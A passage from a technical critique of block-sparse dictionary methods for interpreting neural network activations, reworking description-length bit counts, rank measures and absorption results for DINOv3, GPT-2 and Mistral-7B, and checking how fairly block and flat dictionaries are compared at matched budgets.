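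The coefficients could narrow the gap further. The code term uses each coefficient's variance around its average, and a flat latent that is always active at about the same strength has little variance, while a block coordinate that traces a ring has more. For 64 active coordinates that account for 80% of the variance, the whole code term is about 180 bits if their contributions are equally strong and uncorrelated. The flat dictionary would therefore have a lower total than the blocks only if its reconstruction were almost perfect and its coefficients took almost no bits. If the blocks of four do reach an R² near 0.8, they very probably have the lower total under the published formula.

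So the flaw in the pairing doesn't necessarily favor blocks. Matching the budgets could raise the best block size. Going from blocks of four to blocks of eight saves another 83 support bits, equivalent to about six percentage points of R². If the coarser grouping lowers R² by less than that, blocks of eight would have the shorter description. The published optimum of about three coordinates per block applies to dictionaries with a fixed number of blocks and may not hold for dictionaries with a fixed number of atoms.

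Two further comparisons would make the result more convincing. The best Grassmannian blocks should be compared with the vanilla BSF with b = 1, or with whichever flat dictionary has the shortest description, because the flat Grassmannian BSF has to reuse its decoder as its encoder, while a standard SAE learns the two separately. A dense code with no dictionary would also be a useful baseline. Under the smooth formula, it takes at most 993 bits at the 20% level, and fewer if the activation's entries are correlated. The flat dictionary in the table could well take more than that. With an R² of 0.8 and an evenly spread residual, it would take 664 + 180 + 384 = 1,228 bits before counting the dictionary, and the blocks of four would take 728.

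When blocks are large, a block dictionary's extra coefficients can take more bits than it saves by having fewer active latents to name. *bsf_071226*, an unreviewed model card for a BSF trained on the language model Qwen3-8B, reports that 16 active blocks of 64 coordinates explain 84.8% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for an SAE with 80 active latents. The BSF therefore has 1,024 coefficients to encode, compared with 80 for the SAE. Naming its active blocks takes about 132 bits, while naming the SAE's active latents takes about 885 if the SAE has 65,536 latents in total. The BSF's extra coefficients outweigh that saving once each coefficient takes more than about 0.8 bits on average. At 2 bits per coefficient, the BSF's message is about 2,180 bits long and the SAE's is about 1,045, not counting the bits needed for the residuals.

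### Decoder norms and the vanilla optimum

Fel and colleagues claim that all three BSFs describe activations more compactly than flat dictionaries. A blog post about the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* by Fel, Kowal and Byun, also credits BSFs in general with a lower description length. For the vanilla variant, however, the best block size is sometimes 1, which means the flat dictionary has the shortest description on its curve. The claim can therefore hold for this variant only at settings where the best size is 2 or 3.

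Fel and colleagues attribute the vanilla result to its unconstrained dictionary, which can spread a feature's structure across separate atoms. The way they measure the code may also contribute. The vanilla decoder caps the sum of the squared lengths of a block's atoms at 1. A flat latent can therefore have one atom of length 1, but four equally long atoms in a block can each have a length of at most ½. To contribute the same amount to the reconstruction, the block's coordinates must be twice as large. Their variances are then four times as large, and the formula gives each coordinate an extra bit.

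When all the coordinates vary well above the permitted error, the extra length is at least (b/2)·log₂ b bits per active block, because perpendicular atoms of equal length span the largest volume for a fixed sum of squared lengths. This lower bound is 1 bit for blocks of two, 2.4 for blocks of three, 4 for blocks of four and 32 for blocks of sixteen. With 64 active blocks, a vanilla dictionary takes at least 64 bits more than it would with perpendicular unit atoms if b = 2, and at least 256 more if b = 4. Differences of that size could easily move a shallow minimum.

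The extra bits add accuracy that isn't needed. When an atom has a length of ½, an error in its coordinate causes an error half as large in the activation. The formula holds the coordinate error fixed, so larger vanilla blocks are transmitted more precisely than smaller ones. The dictionary term doesn't compensate, because it counts only the numbers needed to specify each subspace, not the lengths or angles of its atoms.

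The Grassmannian BSF avoids this problem because its atoms are perpendicular and have unit length, so an error in its coordinates produces an error of the same size in the activation. The scale factor γ doesn't change this because it acts before decoding. The Grassmannian BSF's results are therefore the more trustworthy of the two, although the pairing problem affects both.

For the Group Lasso BSF, the bias could be in the opposite direction. Its training penalty depends on the size of the coordinates, and Fel and colleagues list no limit on its decoder. Without one, training can lower the penalty by making the atoms longer and the coordinates smaller. The reconstruction stays the same, but the formula assigns fewer bits to the code.

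The three variants would be easy to put on the same scale. The code term could use the variances of each block's contribution to the activation, D_g z_g, instead of those of the raw coordinates. The contributions' variances don't depend on the atoms' lengths or their orientation within the subspace. Fel and colleagues already find the principal axes of these contributions when they visualize a block. Applying the same step to the bit count would test whether vanilla blocks really work best with fewer coordinates than Grassmannian ones.

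### Blocks that are rarely or always active

So far, few published responses have examined the bit count. Jerpelea and Ananthram compared a Grassmannian BSF with an SAE that has s·b active atoms and the same number of parameters, a comparison missing from the DINOv3 curves. They measured how well each recovers known synthetic features, but didn't count bits. In a forum thread about the paper, one reader objected that BSFs still fit an approximation, and would prefer to read a manifold's exact shape from the network's weights. The residual term partly addresses the concern about approximation, since a poorer fit makes the message longer, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the fitted subspaces.

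The assumption that every set of active blocks is equally likely can be far from true. An extreme example is an earlier BSF on Qwen3-8B, described in the model card *bsf_070926*. Its dictionary has 4,096 blocks, of which 16 are active on each token, but only 362 are ever used. About eight are always on and together carry roughly half of the energy.

The published support term would assign this dictionary 148 bits per token. A sender who knows which 362 blocks are in use needs only 91 bits. If eight of those blocks are always active, the sender only has to choose eight from the other 354, which takes 52 bits. The published term would then be almost three times as large as necessary, even before accounting for which of the remaining blocks tend to be active together. This dictionary has blocks of 64 coordinates and comes from a language model, so the correction may be much smaller for DINOv3.

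Flat dictionaries can have uneven firing rates too, and a coder that used the real rates could save more bits on them because their support term is larger. In the matched example, the support takes 664 bits for the flat dictionary and 164 for the blocks of four. To remove the blocks' advantage, the coder would have to save about 500 more bits on the flat support than on the block support. Fel and colleagues already measure how often each block is active, because the code term requires it. Those rates would be enough to replace log₂ C(G, s) with the sum of the latents' separate entropies.

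## How many coordinates a block uses, and whether it holds one feature

A block with 16 coordinates may vary mainly along three of its axes. When active, it adds 1 to block L0 and 16 to coordinate L0, and neither count reflects those three dimensions. An alternative is to add up the number of dimensions each active block uses. Different measures of that number can disagree by a factor of three or more on the same block, and none of them shows whether the block holds one feature or several.

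### Measures of used dimensions

The measures start from the covariance of a block's coordinates over the inputs where the block is active. Its eigenvalues v₁, v₂, … are the variances along the block's principal axes, and p_j is each axis's share of the total. Fel and colleagues use three measures:

- The stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest variance.
- The participation ratio is (Σv)²/Σv².
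- The effective rank is exp(−Σ p·ln p), the exponential of the entropy of the shares.

Each measure equals 1 when all the variance lies along one axis, and b when b axes share it equally. Between these extremes, the stable rank gives weak axes the least weight and the effective rank gives them the most. Fel and colleagues also report utilization, which is the effective rank divided by b.

The table shows these measures for two blocks. The first has variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1. The second has 16 coordinates; one axis holds a third of the variance, and the other 15 share the rest equally.

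| Measure | Variances 4, 2, 1, 1 | 16 coordinates, one strong axis |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank of the code matrix | 2 | 3 |
| Stable rank of the covariance | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Participation ratio | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| Effective rank | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| Axes needed for 90% of the variance | 4 | 14 |
| Utilization | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The stable rank has two rows because its value depends on which matrix is used. It is the sum of the matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the matrix of centered codes, with one row per input, the squared singular values are proportional to the variances, so the first block's stable rank is 8/4 = 2. For the covariance matrix, the singular values are the variances themselves, so the formula squares the variances and gives 22/16 = 1.375.

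Fel and colleagues describe the statistic in their main text as the stable rank of the per-block code, but in their appendix they define it on the code covariance. Their released software should show which version they plotted. The choice could change the result considerably, since in a block of 16, a covariance stable rank of 3 can correspond to a code-matrix stable rank anywhere from 3 to 6.5.

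Rotating a block's atoms leaves all of these measures unchanged, which is an advantage over coordinate L0, but stretching or tilting the atoms changes them. For example, if two atoms in a vanilla block are parallel, the code can vary in two coordinates while the block's contribution moves along a single line. As with the bit count, measuring the contribution instead of the code would avoid this problem.

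The measures also ignore the absolute size of the variances. Suppose a block's coordinates are always near (5, 0, 0, 0), with the same small amount of noise on each. The block contributes essentially one direction, but its effective rank is 4 because only the noise varies. A bit count accounts for size better because it compares each variance with the permitted distortion. With variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1, a distortion of 1 gives 1.5 bits over two axes, and a distortion of ¼ gives 5.5 bits over all four. The number of axes a block uses therefore depends on how accurately the receiver needs the activation.

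### The DINOv3 blocks

As Fel and colleagues increased the block size to 16, the mean stable rank leveled off between 2 and 4. They conclude that DINOv3's features are roughly three-dimensional on average. TechTalks' *Why Goodfire’s block-sparse featurizers are a breakthrough in AI interpretability* (2026) quotes these Goodfire researchers as writing that a block "rarely exceeds a stable rank of 4". This is a stronger claim than one about the mean, which would also be 3 if half the blocks had a stable rank of 1 and half had 5.

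Utilization suggests more dimensions than stable rank does. At b = 16, it was about 0.6 to 0.66 for the vanilla and Grassmannian variants, which corresponds to an effective rank of about 10. This is consistent with a stable rank of three. The second block in the table has a stable rank of 3 and an effective rank of 11.5, because its three strongest axes hold only 42% of the variance and the rest is spread over many weak axes. Describing it as three-dimensional would leave out more than half of its variance.

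The Group Lasso variant had a utilization of about 0.17, or an effective rank of 2.7. Fel and colleagues attribute this to Group Lasso's shrinkage, which concentrates each block on a few directions. All three variants learned from the same activations, so the number of dimensions a block uses depends on the training method as well as on the network's features.

Suppose 16 blocks of 16 coordinates are active. Block L0 is then 16 and coordinate L0 is 256. If each block has a stable rank of three, the stable ranks sum to 48. The effective ranks sum to 154 to 169 for the vanilla and Grassmannian variants and to 44 for Group Lasso. Any of these counts might be a reasonable replacement for L0, but the comparison with a flat dictionary would be very different depending on which one is matched.

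Fel and colleagues think the stable rank and the bit-optimal block size of two to four reflect the same fact. The numbers agree, but the effective ranks near 10 make the agreement less convincing. If the features filled about three dimensions and the blocks left their other coordinates unused, the effective rank would also be near three.

### Why spare coordinates fill up

Reconstruction loss does little to keep a block's unneeded coordinates at zero. Suppose a feature spans three dimensions and its block has 16. The encoder still computes the other 13 coordinates from the whole activation, so they capture parts of whatever else the activation contains. Keeping them can lower the error, and training can also align the extra atoms with features that often occur alongside the first one.

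As a remedy, Dalili and Mahdavi added a penalty on the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of each block's reconstruction map D_g E_g. They tested it on synthetic activations, each the sum of eight features from a set of 128 whose dimensions ranged from 1 to 8. Their dictionary had 128 blocks of 10 coordinates and activated eight blocks per input.

If a block alone reconstructs a direction with variance v, the best singular value w under the penalty minimizes v(1 − w)² + λw, which gives w = 1 − λ/(2v). If v is at most λ/2, the best value is zero and the block drops the direction. The penalty also shrinks the directions the block keeps, just as the penalty in a ReLU SAE shrinks coefficients.

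| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of blocks matched to one-dimensional features | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Rank of blocks matched to eight-dimensional features | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Explained variance | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Dalili and Mahdavi also use the term "effective rank", but they define it as the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to at least 90% of the sum of all the squares. They compute it for the map, so it measures how many directions a block can pass on, not how much the code varies along them.

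Without the penalty, blocks matched to one-dimensional and eight-dimensional features differed in rank by only 1, so the measured rank is almost useless for judging a feature's dimension. With the penalty, they differed by 3.7, which makes the rank useful for ordering features by dimension. But a block matched to a one-dimensional feature still had a rank of about four, so using the rank as an estimate of dimension would badly overestimate the simplest features.

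The synthetic test used a penalty coefficient of 300, while the GPT-2 runs used 0.5. The right coefficient depends on the scale of the activations, so the ranks measured in the synthetic test do not indicate how many dimensions the GPT-2 blocks use.

### One angle in several dimensions

Even a correct rank is only the number of dimensions a feature spans, which can exceed the number of independent ways the feature varies. A circle spans two dimensions, but one angle determines a point on it. A helix and a sphere both span three dimensions, but locating a point takes one number on the helix and two on the sphere.

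Fel and colleagues found a more elaborate case in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Researchers had already found neurons in it that respond to curves at particular orientations, and SAEs divide those orientations into narrower ranges. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16 coordinates per block, and one block stayed active at every orientation. They then fed the network synthetic curves at orientations θ from 0 to 360 degrees and recorded the block's contribution m(θ).

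Because m(θ) returns to its starting point after a full turn, it is a sum of harmonics:

m(θ) = mean + Σ_ω [a_ω cos(ωθ) + b_ω sin(ωθ)],

where a_ω and b_ω are vectors in activation space. Each harmonic traces a loop in a plane and goes around it ω times per full turn. The first three held 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second harmonic has the same value when a curve turns by 180 degrees, and Fel and colleagues suggest that neurons whose responses repeat every 180 degrees read from it.

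The first three harmonics can span six dimensions even though only one angle varies. If their planes are perpendicular and each harmonic splits its variance equally between two axes, the strongest axis holds about 29.5% of the variance, the stable rank is 3.4, and the effective rank is about 6.5. So a single angle can produce a stable rank in the same range as the DINOv3 average, and a stable rank of three doesn't imply that a feature varies in three independent ways.

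The higher harmonics carry useful information about the angle. For two nearby orientations, the squared distance between their contributions is proportional to the sum of each harmonic's share of the variance times its squared frequency, ω². The fourth harmonic holds another 7% of the curve block's variance and higher ones hold the rest, so this sum is at least 4.4, compared with 1 for a circle with the same total variance. Neighboring orientations are therefore more than twice as far apart as on the circle, which makes them easier to distinguish.

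Harmonics can describe any periodic response, so Fel and colleagues checked whether noise could explain the result. They kept the first harmonic of the block's input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal energy, and passed the altered input through the same block. The second and third harmonics then held about 0.04% of the variance each, far below the measured 18.3% and 12.0%. In the network's response before the block, they held 25.9% and 16.8%.

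This rules out unstructured noise. But the noise changed independently from one orientation to the next, which spread its variance over hundreds of harmonics, so any response that changes smoothly with orientation would put more variance into the low harmonics than the noise did. The test also doesn't show that the harmonics belong to one feature. A straight line looks the same after a 180-degree turn, so the second harmonic could belong to a separate feature for line orientation. The two features would change together in a sweep that varies only θ. Showing the network straight lines would help separate them, because a line feature should then activate the second harmonic without the first.

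### Tests for a single feature

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) call a multidimensional feature irreducible if it can't be broken down into simpler features that are independent or that don't occur together. They test for each case separately, and both tests allow the coordinates to be rotated first.

The separability test checks whether the coordinates can be rotated and then split into two statistically independent sets. It computes the mutual information between the two sets, which is the number of bits that one set provides about the other, and takes the lowest value over all rotations. A value near zero means that the feature is reducible.

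The mixture test checks whether a feature is made of cases that don't occur together, at least one of which lies in a lower-dimensional space. It searches for the line, plane or hyperplane with the most points in a narrow band around it. If a large share of the points fall within that band, the feature is probably a mixture.

Three blocks with two coordinates show what these tests add to the rank. In the first, the points form a ring. In the second, two features with independent strengths fill a square. In the third, two features that never occur together form a cross, with each feature on its own line. If the variances along both axes are equal, every rank measure gives 2 for all three blocks. The separability test identifies the square and the mixture test identifies the cross, so only the ring counts as irreducible.

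The tests depend on the shape of the distribution, so a block can fail them even if it fills many dimensions. If its coordinates are jointly Gaussian, they are independent along the block's principal axes, which makes the block reducible. The search also gets harder as blocks grow, because rotations have more angles (one in two dimensions, 15 in six and 120 in 16) and mutual information is difficult to estimate in many dimensions.

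### Blocks that cover several categories

The theory behind SASA doesn't rule out packing, where several features share a block. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, with a small nuclear-norm penalty and one active block per input, the best dictionary puts a feature that covers a whole sphere into a single block. But the theorem assumes that the activations contain only that feature, so it doesn't show whether that block would also hold others.

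Some of their trained blocks may pack several features together. Group 1473 of the GPT-2 dictionary responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy distinct regions of its six-dimensional space. Group 1711 separates sports, championships and awards into three clusters. Each block could hold one broad feature whose coordinates give the category, or several narrower features.

A single token usually names a day or a month, not both, so the mixture test is more relevant for group 1473. Distinct regions in a plot are compatible with either a mixture or a single feature. The block is probably a mixture if weekday tokens lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace that the other categories don't share. The case for one feature is stronger if every category varies in all six dimensions and only the centers differ.

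The months of group 1473 also form a circle in one plot, but Dalili and Mahdavi produced it by fitting a linear projection that moves the 12 monthly averages toward evenly spaced points on a circle. With six coordinates and an offset, this fit would explain about 55% of the variance on average even if the monthly averages were random. The circle is therefore weak evidence that the block represents the calendar as a ring.

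Six dimensions may also be too few for everything GPT-2 represents about time. Dalili and Mahdavi used a flat SAE to reconstruct the temporal part of the model's activations and needed 10 principal axes to account for 90% of the variance. A six-dimensional block can therefore hold parts of several temporal features without holding any of them completely.

Interventions can test whether a network uses two parts of its representation separately. In the language model Mistral-7B, months and weekdays have different SASA blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi gave the model prompts such as "The event happened in May. The event happened in" and removed one block's subspace from the activation at the first month name. Removing the month block lowered the probability of another month name from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing the weekday block lowered it only to 84.7%. The same method could test for packing within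 a single block that responds to both months and weekdays. It would be good evidence of packing if removing the weekday directions left predictions of months intact and removing the month directions left predictions of weekdays intact.

### Stability across dictionaries

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that every feature is a single direction with a nonnegative strength. It also assumes that at most K of M such features describe each activation exactly, that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, and that no combination of up to 2K atoms nearly cancels out. Under these conditions, any exact dictionary needs at least K active atoms for some inputs, and any exact dictionary with fewer than M atoms in total needs at least 2K for some inputs.

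A ring centered on the origin doesn't fit these assumptions. If two inputs contain only the ring feature and lie at opposite points on it, their activations add up to zero, so the atoms that describe them cancel out, which isn't allowed under the theory. We therefore can't use the uniqueness theorem to show that such a ring is really a set of one-dimensional features.

The theory suggests another test for blocks. Peng and colleagues prove that larger dictionaries should keep the common features that smaller ones find, if training uses a suitable sparsity. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn whole passages into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of the features matched.

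If a block contains several one-dimensional features, flat SAEs of different widths should find the same directions inside its subspace. If it contains a ring, those directions should vary from one SAE to another, as they did in the comparison by Bhalla and colleagues. The 70% figure is an average over all features, so a substantial minority could still need more than one direction.

Even stable directions wouldn't always show whether a block holds one feature. Peng and colleagues point out that no method can disentangle two features that occur on exactly the same inputs. Within a block, the separability test might still distinguish such a pair if their strengths vary independently and their directions are perpendicular. If their strengths also rise and fall together, the pair behaves as one direction on that data, and only different inputs or an intervention could show that there are two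 features.

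## Comparing dictionaries at matched budgets: GPT-2 and synthetic tests

A block dictionary and a flat dictionary can't match on every measure. If both have 24,576 atoms and 120 active coordinates, they still differ in active latents, support bits and usually error. The table lists quantities a researcher might match and the dictionary each choice favors, for the six-coordinate blocks of the GPT-2 example.

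| Matched quantity | Which dictionary gains |
|---|---|
| Atoms | Flat, since the same parameters give it six times as many latents |
| Active coordinates | Flat on reconstruction, since it can combine any atoms |
| Active latents | Block on reconstruction, since it sends six times as many coefficients |
| Support bits | Block, since 179 bits name 20 blocks (120 coefficients) but only 15 atoms |
| Total bits | Neither by design, but the result depends on the precision of the coefficients |
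| Reconstruction error | Whichever uses more bits, unless the comparison also reports the bits |
| Training tokens | Whichever learns from fewer examples |

Dalili and Mahdavi argue that flat dictionaries need more examples because every line in a tiling has to receive some. If N lines tile a feature and each input activates one line, a probability of 1 − δ that all N lines are activated requires at least (N − 1)·ln(N(1 − δ)/δ) inputs. For the 32-line circle and δ = 5%, that is about 200 inputs, whereas two noiseless points in different directions determine the circle's plane. An average GPT-2 latent is active on 1.5 million tokens during training, far more than either number, so the amount of data is unlikely to decide the GPT-2 comparison except for very rare features.

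### The GPT-2 comparison

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three flat designs (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs) using the same number of atoms, active coordinates and training tokens. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, so the first latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones.

SASA was trained on layer-normalized activations, which all have about the same length, and with a learning-rate warmup. The flat SAEs had neither. Without normalization, tokens with large activations count for more in the flat SAEs' training error. Retraining the flat SAEs with SASA's settings would show whether these differences affect the comparison.

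They measured reconstruction with the cross-entropy (CE) score for GPT-2's next-token predictions, the same scale used with the earlier bit count. SASA's reconstructions add three to four times as much prediction loss as the flat SAEs' do. Their scores, 98.7% for SASA and 99.6% to 99.7% for the flat SAEs, look close only because 0% on this scale means replacing a whole layer with zeros, which greatly increases the loss.

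The case for SASA rests mainly on absorption, in which one latent takes over part of another latent's feature. For example, a latent may be active on most words that start with S but not on "short", because a separate latent for "short" already includes the S direction. Anyone who uses the first latent to find words that start with S will then miss "short".

The first-letter test measures absorption in four steps:

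1. A linear probe on GPT-2's activations finds a direction for each letter.
2. Sparse probes select the letter's main latents, adding another one only if it raises the F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy) by more than 0.03.
3. On words that the linear probe classifies correctly, the test measures how much of the activation's component along the letter's direction comes from the main latents.
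4. If they supply too little, it looks for other latents that supply the rest.

Mean absorption is the average share of the component supplied by up to three other latents, counted only when they together supply at least 40%. Full absorption is the fraction of words on which every main latent is below 10⁻⁸ and a single other latent supplies at least 40% of the component.

Dalili and Mahdavi also built a version for ten concept families, such as weekdays, colors and countries. The first-letter test scores each SASA coordinate as a separate latent, while the family test scores the whole block. The table gives averages over three seeds.

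| | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE score | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| First letters, mean absorption | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| First letters, full absorption | 22.8% | 21.4% | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| Families, mean absorption | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Families, full absorption | 25.0% | 29.6% | 25.2% | 10.9% |

SASA's absorption was at most about half that of the best flat SAE on all four measures. SASA also identified the members of a family more accurately, but written explanations predicted its activity less well.

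### How the tests treat a block

Both tests may favor blocks for reasons unrelated to how well they represent a feature. The first-letter test counts a case as full absorption only if all the main latents are almost exactly zero. A flat latent is zero whenever TopK drops it, but a SASA coordinate is almost never zero while its block is active, even if it contributes nothing to the letter. A single coordinate above the threshold therefore rules out full absorption.

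Mean absorption can also miss some cases of absorption by a block. If a letter's direction is spread over six coordinates of an absorbing block, the best three may supply less than 40% of the component, and the test then records no absorption. The result depends on the block's axes, which are arbitrary. Repeating the test after randomly rotating each block's atoms would show how much the choice of axes affects the scores.

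The family test avoids the axis problem by using the block's total contribution, but it compares a unit with six directions to a unit with one. A flat SAE might have separate latents for different countries, and the sparse probes might leave out the latent for a rare country because it barely improves F1. That latent would count as an absorber, while a block could represent the same country along one of its directions.

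Block size has a large effect on family absorption. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the block size b from 6 to 2, keeping 120 active coordinates, mean family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka SAE's 46.4%. Mean first-letter absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

### The same comparison at equal next-token loss

The appendix repeats the comparison at three dictionary widths (12,288, 24,576 and 49,152 atoms) and three coordinate L0 values (60, 120 and 240). SASA had the lowest mean family absorption in all nine settings and the lowest full first-letter absorption in eight, but the lowest mean first-letter absorption in only four. Its largest lead on mean first-letter absorption was in the main table's setting, where it scored 10.4 points below the best flat SAE. Its lead in the other settings was at most 5.3 points.

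These settings give SASA and the flat SAEs the same number of active coordinates, so SASA's reconstructions are usually worse. The appendix lists CE scores for every L0 at 12,288 atoms, and there SASA with 240 active coordinates scores about the same as the flat SAEs with 60.

| 12,288 atoms | SASA, L0 = 240 | TopK, L0 = 60 | BatchTopK, L0 = 60 | Matryoshka, L0 = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE score | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
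| First letters, mean absorption | 14.8% | 11.0% | 18.5% | 15.3% |
| First letters, full absorption | 7.2% | 17.0% | 20.7% | 16.0% |
| Families, mean absorption | 36.6% | 43.4% | 48.1% | 45.9% |

SASA keeps its large advantage in full first-letter absorption, the measure that favors coordinates that are never exactly zero. TopK does better on mean first-letter absorption. SASA leads the best flat SAE on families by 6.8 points, compared with 22.5 when every model has 240 active coordinates. This smaller lead is weak evidence because the standard deviations across seeds are 6 to 10 points.

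In a second pairing with lower CE scores, SASA with 120 active coordinates scores 98.5%, and flat SAEs with 30 score 98.7% to 98.8%. Mean family absorption is 25.5% for SASA, 46.8% for TopK, 37.3% for BatchTopK and 26.5% for Matryoshka. SASA still has lower absorption than TopK and BatchTopK but is about level with Matryoshka, whose score varied widely between seeds.

SASA may compare less favorably in the wider dictionaries. If L0 values of 240 and 60 also give similar CE scores at 24,576 atoms, the fair comparison of mean family absorption is 45.7% for SASA against 32.0% for Matryoshka. At 49,152 atoms it would be 58.1% against 29.1%, and SASA would have the highest of the four designs. Full family absorption at 24,576 atoms would still strongly favor SASA, at 0.8% compared with 18.0% for the best flat SAE.

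So at equal next-token loss, the gains in full absorption probably remain, but the gains in mean absorption mostly shrink and may reverse in wider dictionaries. CE scores for the wider dictionaries at each L0 would show whether this reversal occurs.

### Bits at equal next-token loss

In the earlier bit count for GPT-2, the block code used less than half as many bits as a flat code with 120 active latents, but the flat code reconstructed better. The CE scores allow a fairer count. The bit counts in the table again come from numbering the possible supports and assuming 8 bits for each block coordinate and 7 for each nonnegative flat coefficient. The last two columns compare the main SASA dictionary with a TopK SAE that has half as many atoms and the same CE score.

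| | SASA, 99.3% | TopK, 99.2% | SASA, 98.7% | TopK, 98.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 12,288 | 12,288 | 24,576 | 12,288 |
| Active latents | 40 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Active coordinates | 240 | 60 | 120 | 30 |
| Support bits | 280 | 543 | 179 | 300 |
| Coefficient bits | 1,920 | 420 | 960 | 210 |
| Total bits per token | 2,200 | 963 | 1,139 | 510 |

At equal next-token loss, the ranking reverses, and SASA takes more than twice as many bits as TopK. Its support is shorter, but it needs four times as many coefficients.

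The result depends on precision. If flat coefficients still take 7 bits, the two codes would be equally long if block coordinates averaged about 2.8 bits. A code that uses fewer bits for a block's weaker axes might get closer to that average. Coordinates took about 2.8 bits each in the DINOv3 example with 20% distortion, so the two comparisons may disagree partly because GPT-2's activations have to be sent more accurately. The CE scores also come from unrounded coefficients. A proper test would round both codes until their CE scores started to fall, and count the bits at that point.

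### Active latents and the cost of blocks

Absorption may also depend on how many latents are active, since every active latent is a possible absorber. Matching on 120 coordinates may therefore favor SASA in the absorption comparison, because it leaves SASA with 20 active latents and the flat SAEs with 120.

Dalili and Mahdavi swept over block sizes, so we can match dictionaries on active latents instead. The table gives mean family absorption at 12,288 atoms.

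| Active latents | Flat SAEs | b = 2 | b = 4 | b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | not tested | 19.3% | 28.1% | 5.1% |
| 30 | 26.5% to 46.8% | 29.2% | 36.0% | 50.5% |
| 60 | 43.4% to 48.1% | 51.4% | 57.4% | not tested |
| 120 | 49.7% to 52.2% | 78.9% | not tested | not tested |

Absorption rises with the number of active blocks at every block size. With 30 active latents, blocks have no clear advantage over flat SAEs, and with 60 or more they do worse. Much of SASA's published advantage on families could therefore come from activating fewer latents. But that can't fully explain it, because TopK's absorption barely changes between 30 and 120 active latents. Testing flat SAEs with 15 or 20 active latents would help, although their reconstructions would be worse.

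The sweep also suggests that something besides the block structure contributes to SASA's worse reconstruction. With 30 active blocks of two coordinates, SASA has a CE score of 98.2%, compared with 98.7% or more for flat SAEs with 30 active atoms. In principle, the block code should do at least as well on squared error, because if we group a flat dictionary's atoms into pairs, any 30 active atoms lie in at most 30 blocks, and the block code can set the unneeded coordinates to zero.

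SASA's linear encoder can't do this reliably because it can't switch off individual coordinates in an active block. The nuclear-norm penalty also shrinks the reconstruction, and the training settings differ. A better encoder might therefore reduce the gap without changing the kind of dictionary.

The results for Mistral-7B look better for SASA. Compared with a published flat SAE, it reduced mean first-letter absorption from 66.1% to 25.9% and full absorption from 17.0% to 4.4%. It also had a higher CE score (95.1% against 94.1%) and used half the atoms, half the training tokens and 80 active coordinates instead of 285. But the flat model is an older ReLU SAE, trained separately with a penalty on its coefficients. Without a TopK baseline on Mistral, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from blocks and how much from newer training methods.

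### Recovering known manifolds

The correct features of real activations are unknown, so Fel and colleagues also tested their block-sparse featurizers on synthetic data. They placed 128 factors at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and the rest were circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. Each input was the sum of four factors, scaled to the same average size, with no noise.

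The score measures how well one block isolates one factor. For each factor, it is the R² between the factor's true contribution and the reconstruction from the block whose activity best predicts when the factor is present, with every other block zeroed. The three block designs scored between 0.93 and 0.97. A least-squares solution given the correct subspaces scored 0.99, and a TopK SAE scored about 0.53.

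A single atom can't reconstruct a circle, so the SAE was allowed several. According to the paper's appendix, it received its best-fitting atoms, up to the number of dimensions the factor spans: one for a segment, two for a circle and three for a sphere. The blog post by Fel and colleagues describes a slightly different rule, which gives the SAE as many directions as the block has. For a vanilla block of four coordinates, the best size for that design, the appendix's rule gives the SAE two fewer directions than the block when the factor is a circle.

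Either rule tests whether a few atoms capture a factor, not whether the SAE reconstructs it. For example, when 32 lines tile a circle, the full code is accurate to within 5% of the radius, but any two lines cover only a sixteenth of the circle, so the tiling would score about 0.06. A low score is good evidence that the factor is fragmented, which is what Fel and colleagues wanted to show, but it doesn't mean that the information is missing from the code.

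The average of 0.53 also combines easy factors (line segments) with hard ones (curves). The SAE could have recovered both equally well, or it could have recovered the segments perfectly and the curves with an average score of only about 0.06. Separate scores for each kind of factor would show whether the SAE fails on curves in particular. Reporting how many atoms the SAE needs to reach an R² of 0.95 would also help.

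Fel and colleagues report each method at its best configuration, without matching budgets. The best vanilla dictionary had 256 blocks of four atoms each, 1,024 in total, with four blocks active. It therefore used 16 active coordinates to represent four factors that together span about 7.4 dimensions on average. Its number of active blocks also equals the true number of factors, which a researcher wouldn't know for a real network. The test shows that block dictionaries can isolate manifolds when the data fit their assumptions, but it provides little evidence about which dictionary is more economical.

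### Counting active units in SMixAE and MFA

Fel and colleagues ran the same test on two other methods with multidimensional units. Both scored lower than the block-sparse featurizers, and both improved after changes that made them more like block dictionaries.

| | R² as published | R² after changes |
|---|---|---|
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026, divides its encoder's output among "experts" and compresses each expert's part to b numbers. It then keeps the experts with the largest norms across a whole batch. Its sparsity setting is therefore an average block L0, and an individual input can use more or fewer experts. Multiplying this average by b gives the average coordinate L0. A bit count also has to include the bits that encode the number of active experts on each input, because that number varies.

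The changes removed a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values, and kept a fixed number of experts for every input. The second change suits this test, where every input contains exactly four factors. Testing each change separately would show which one matters.

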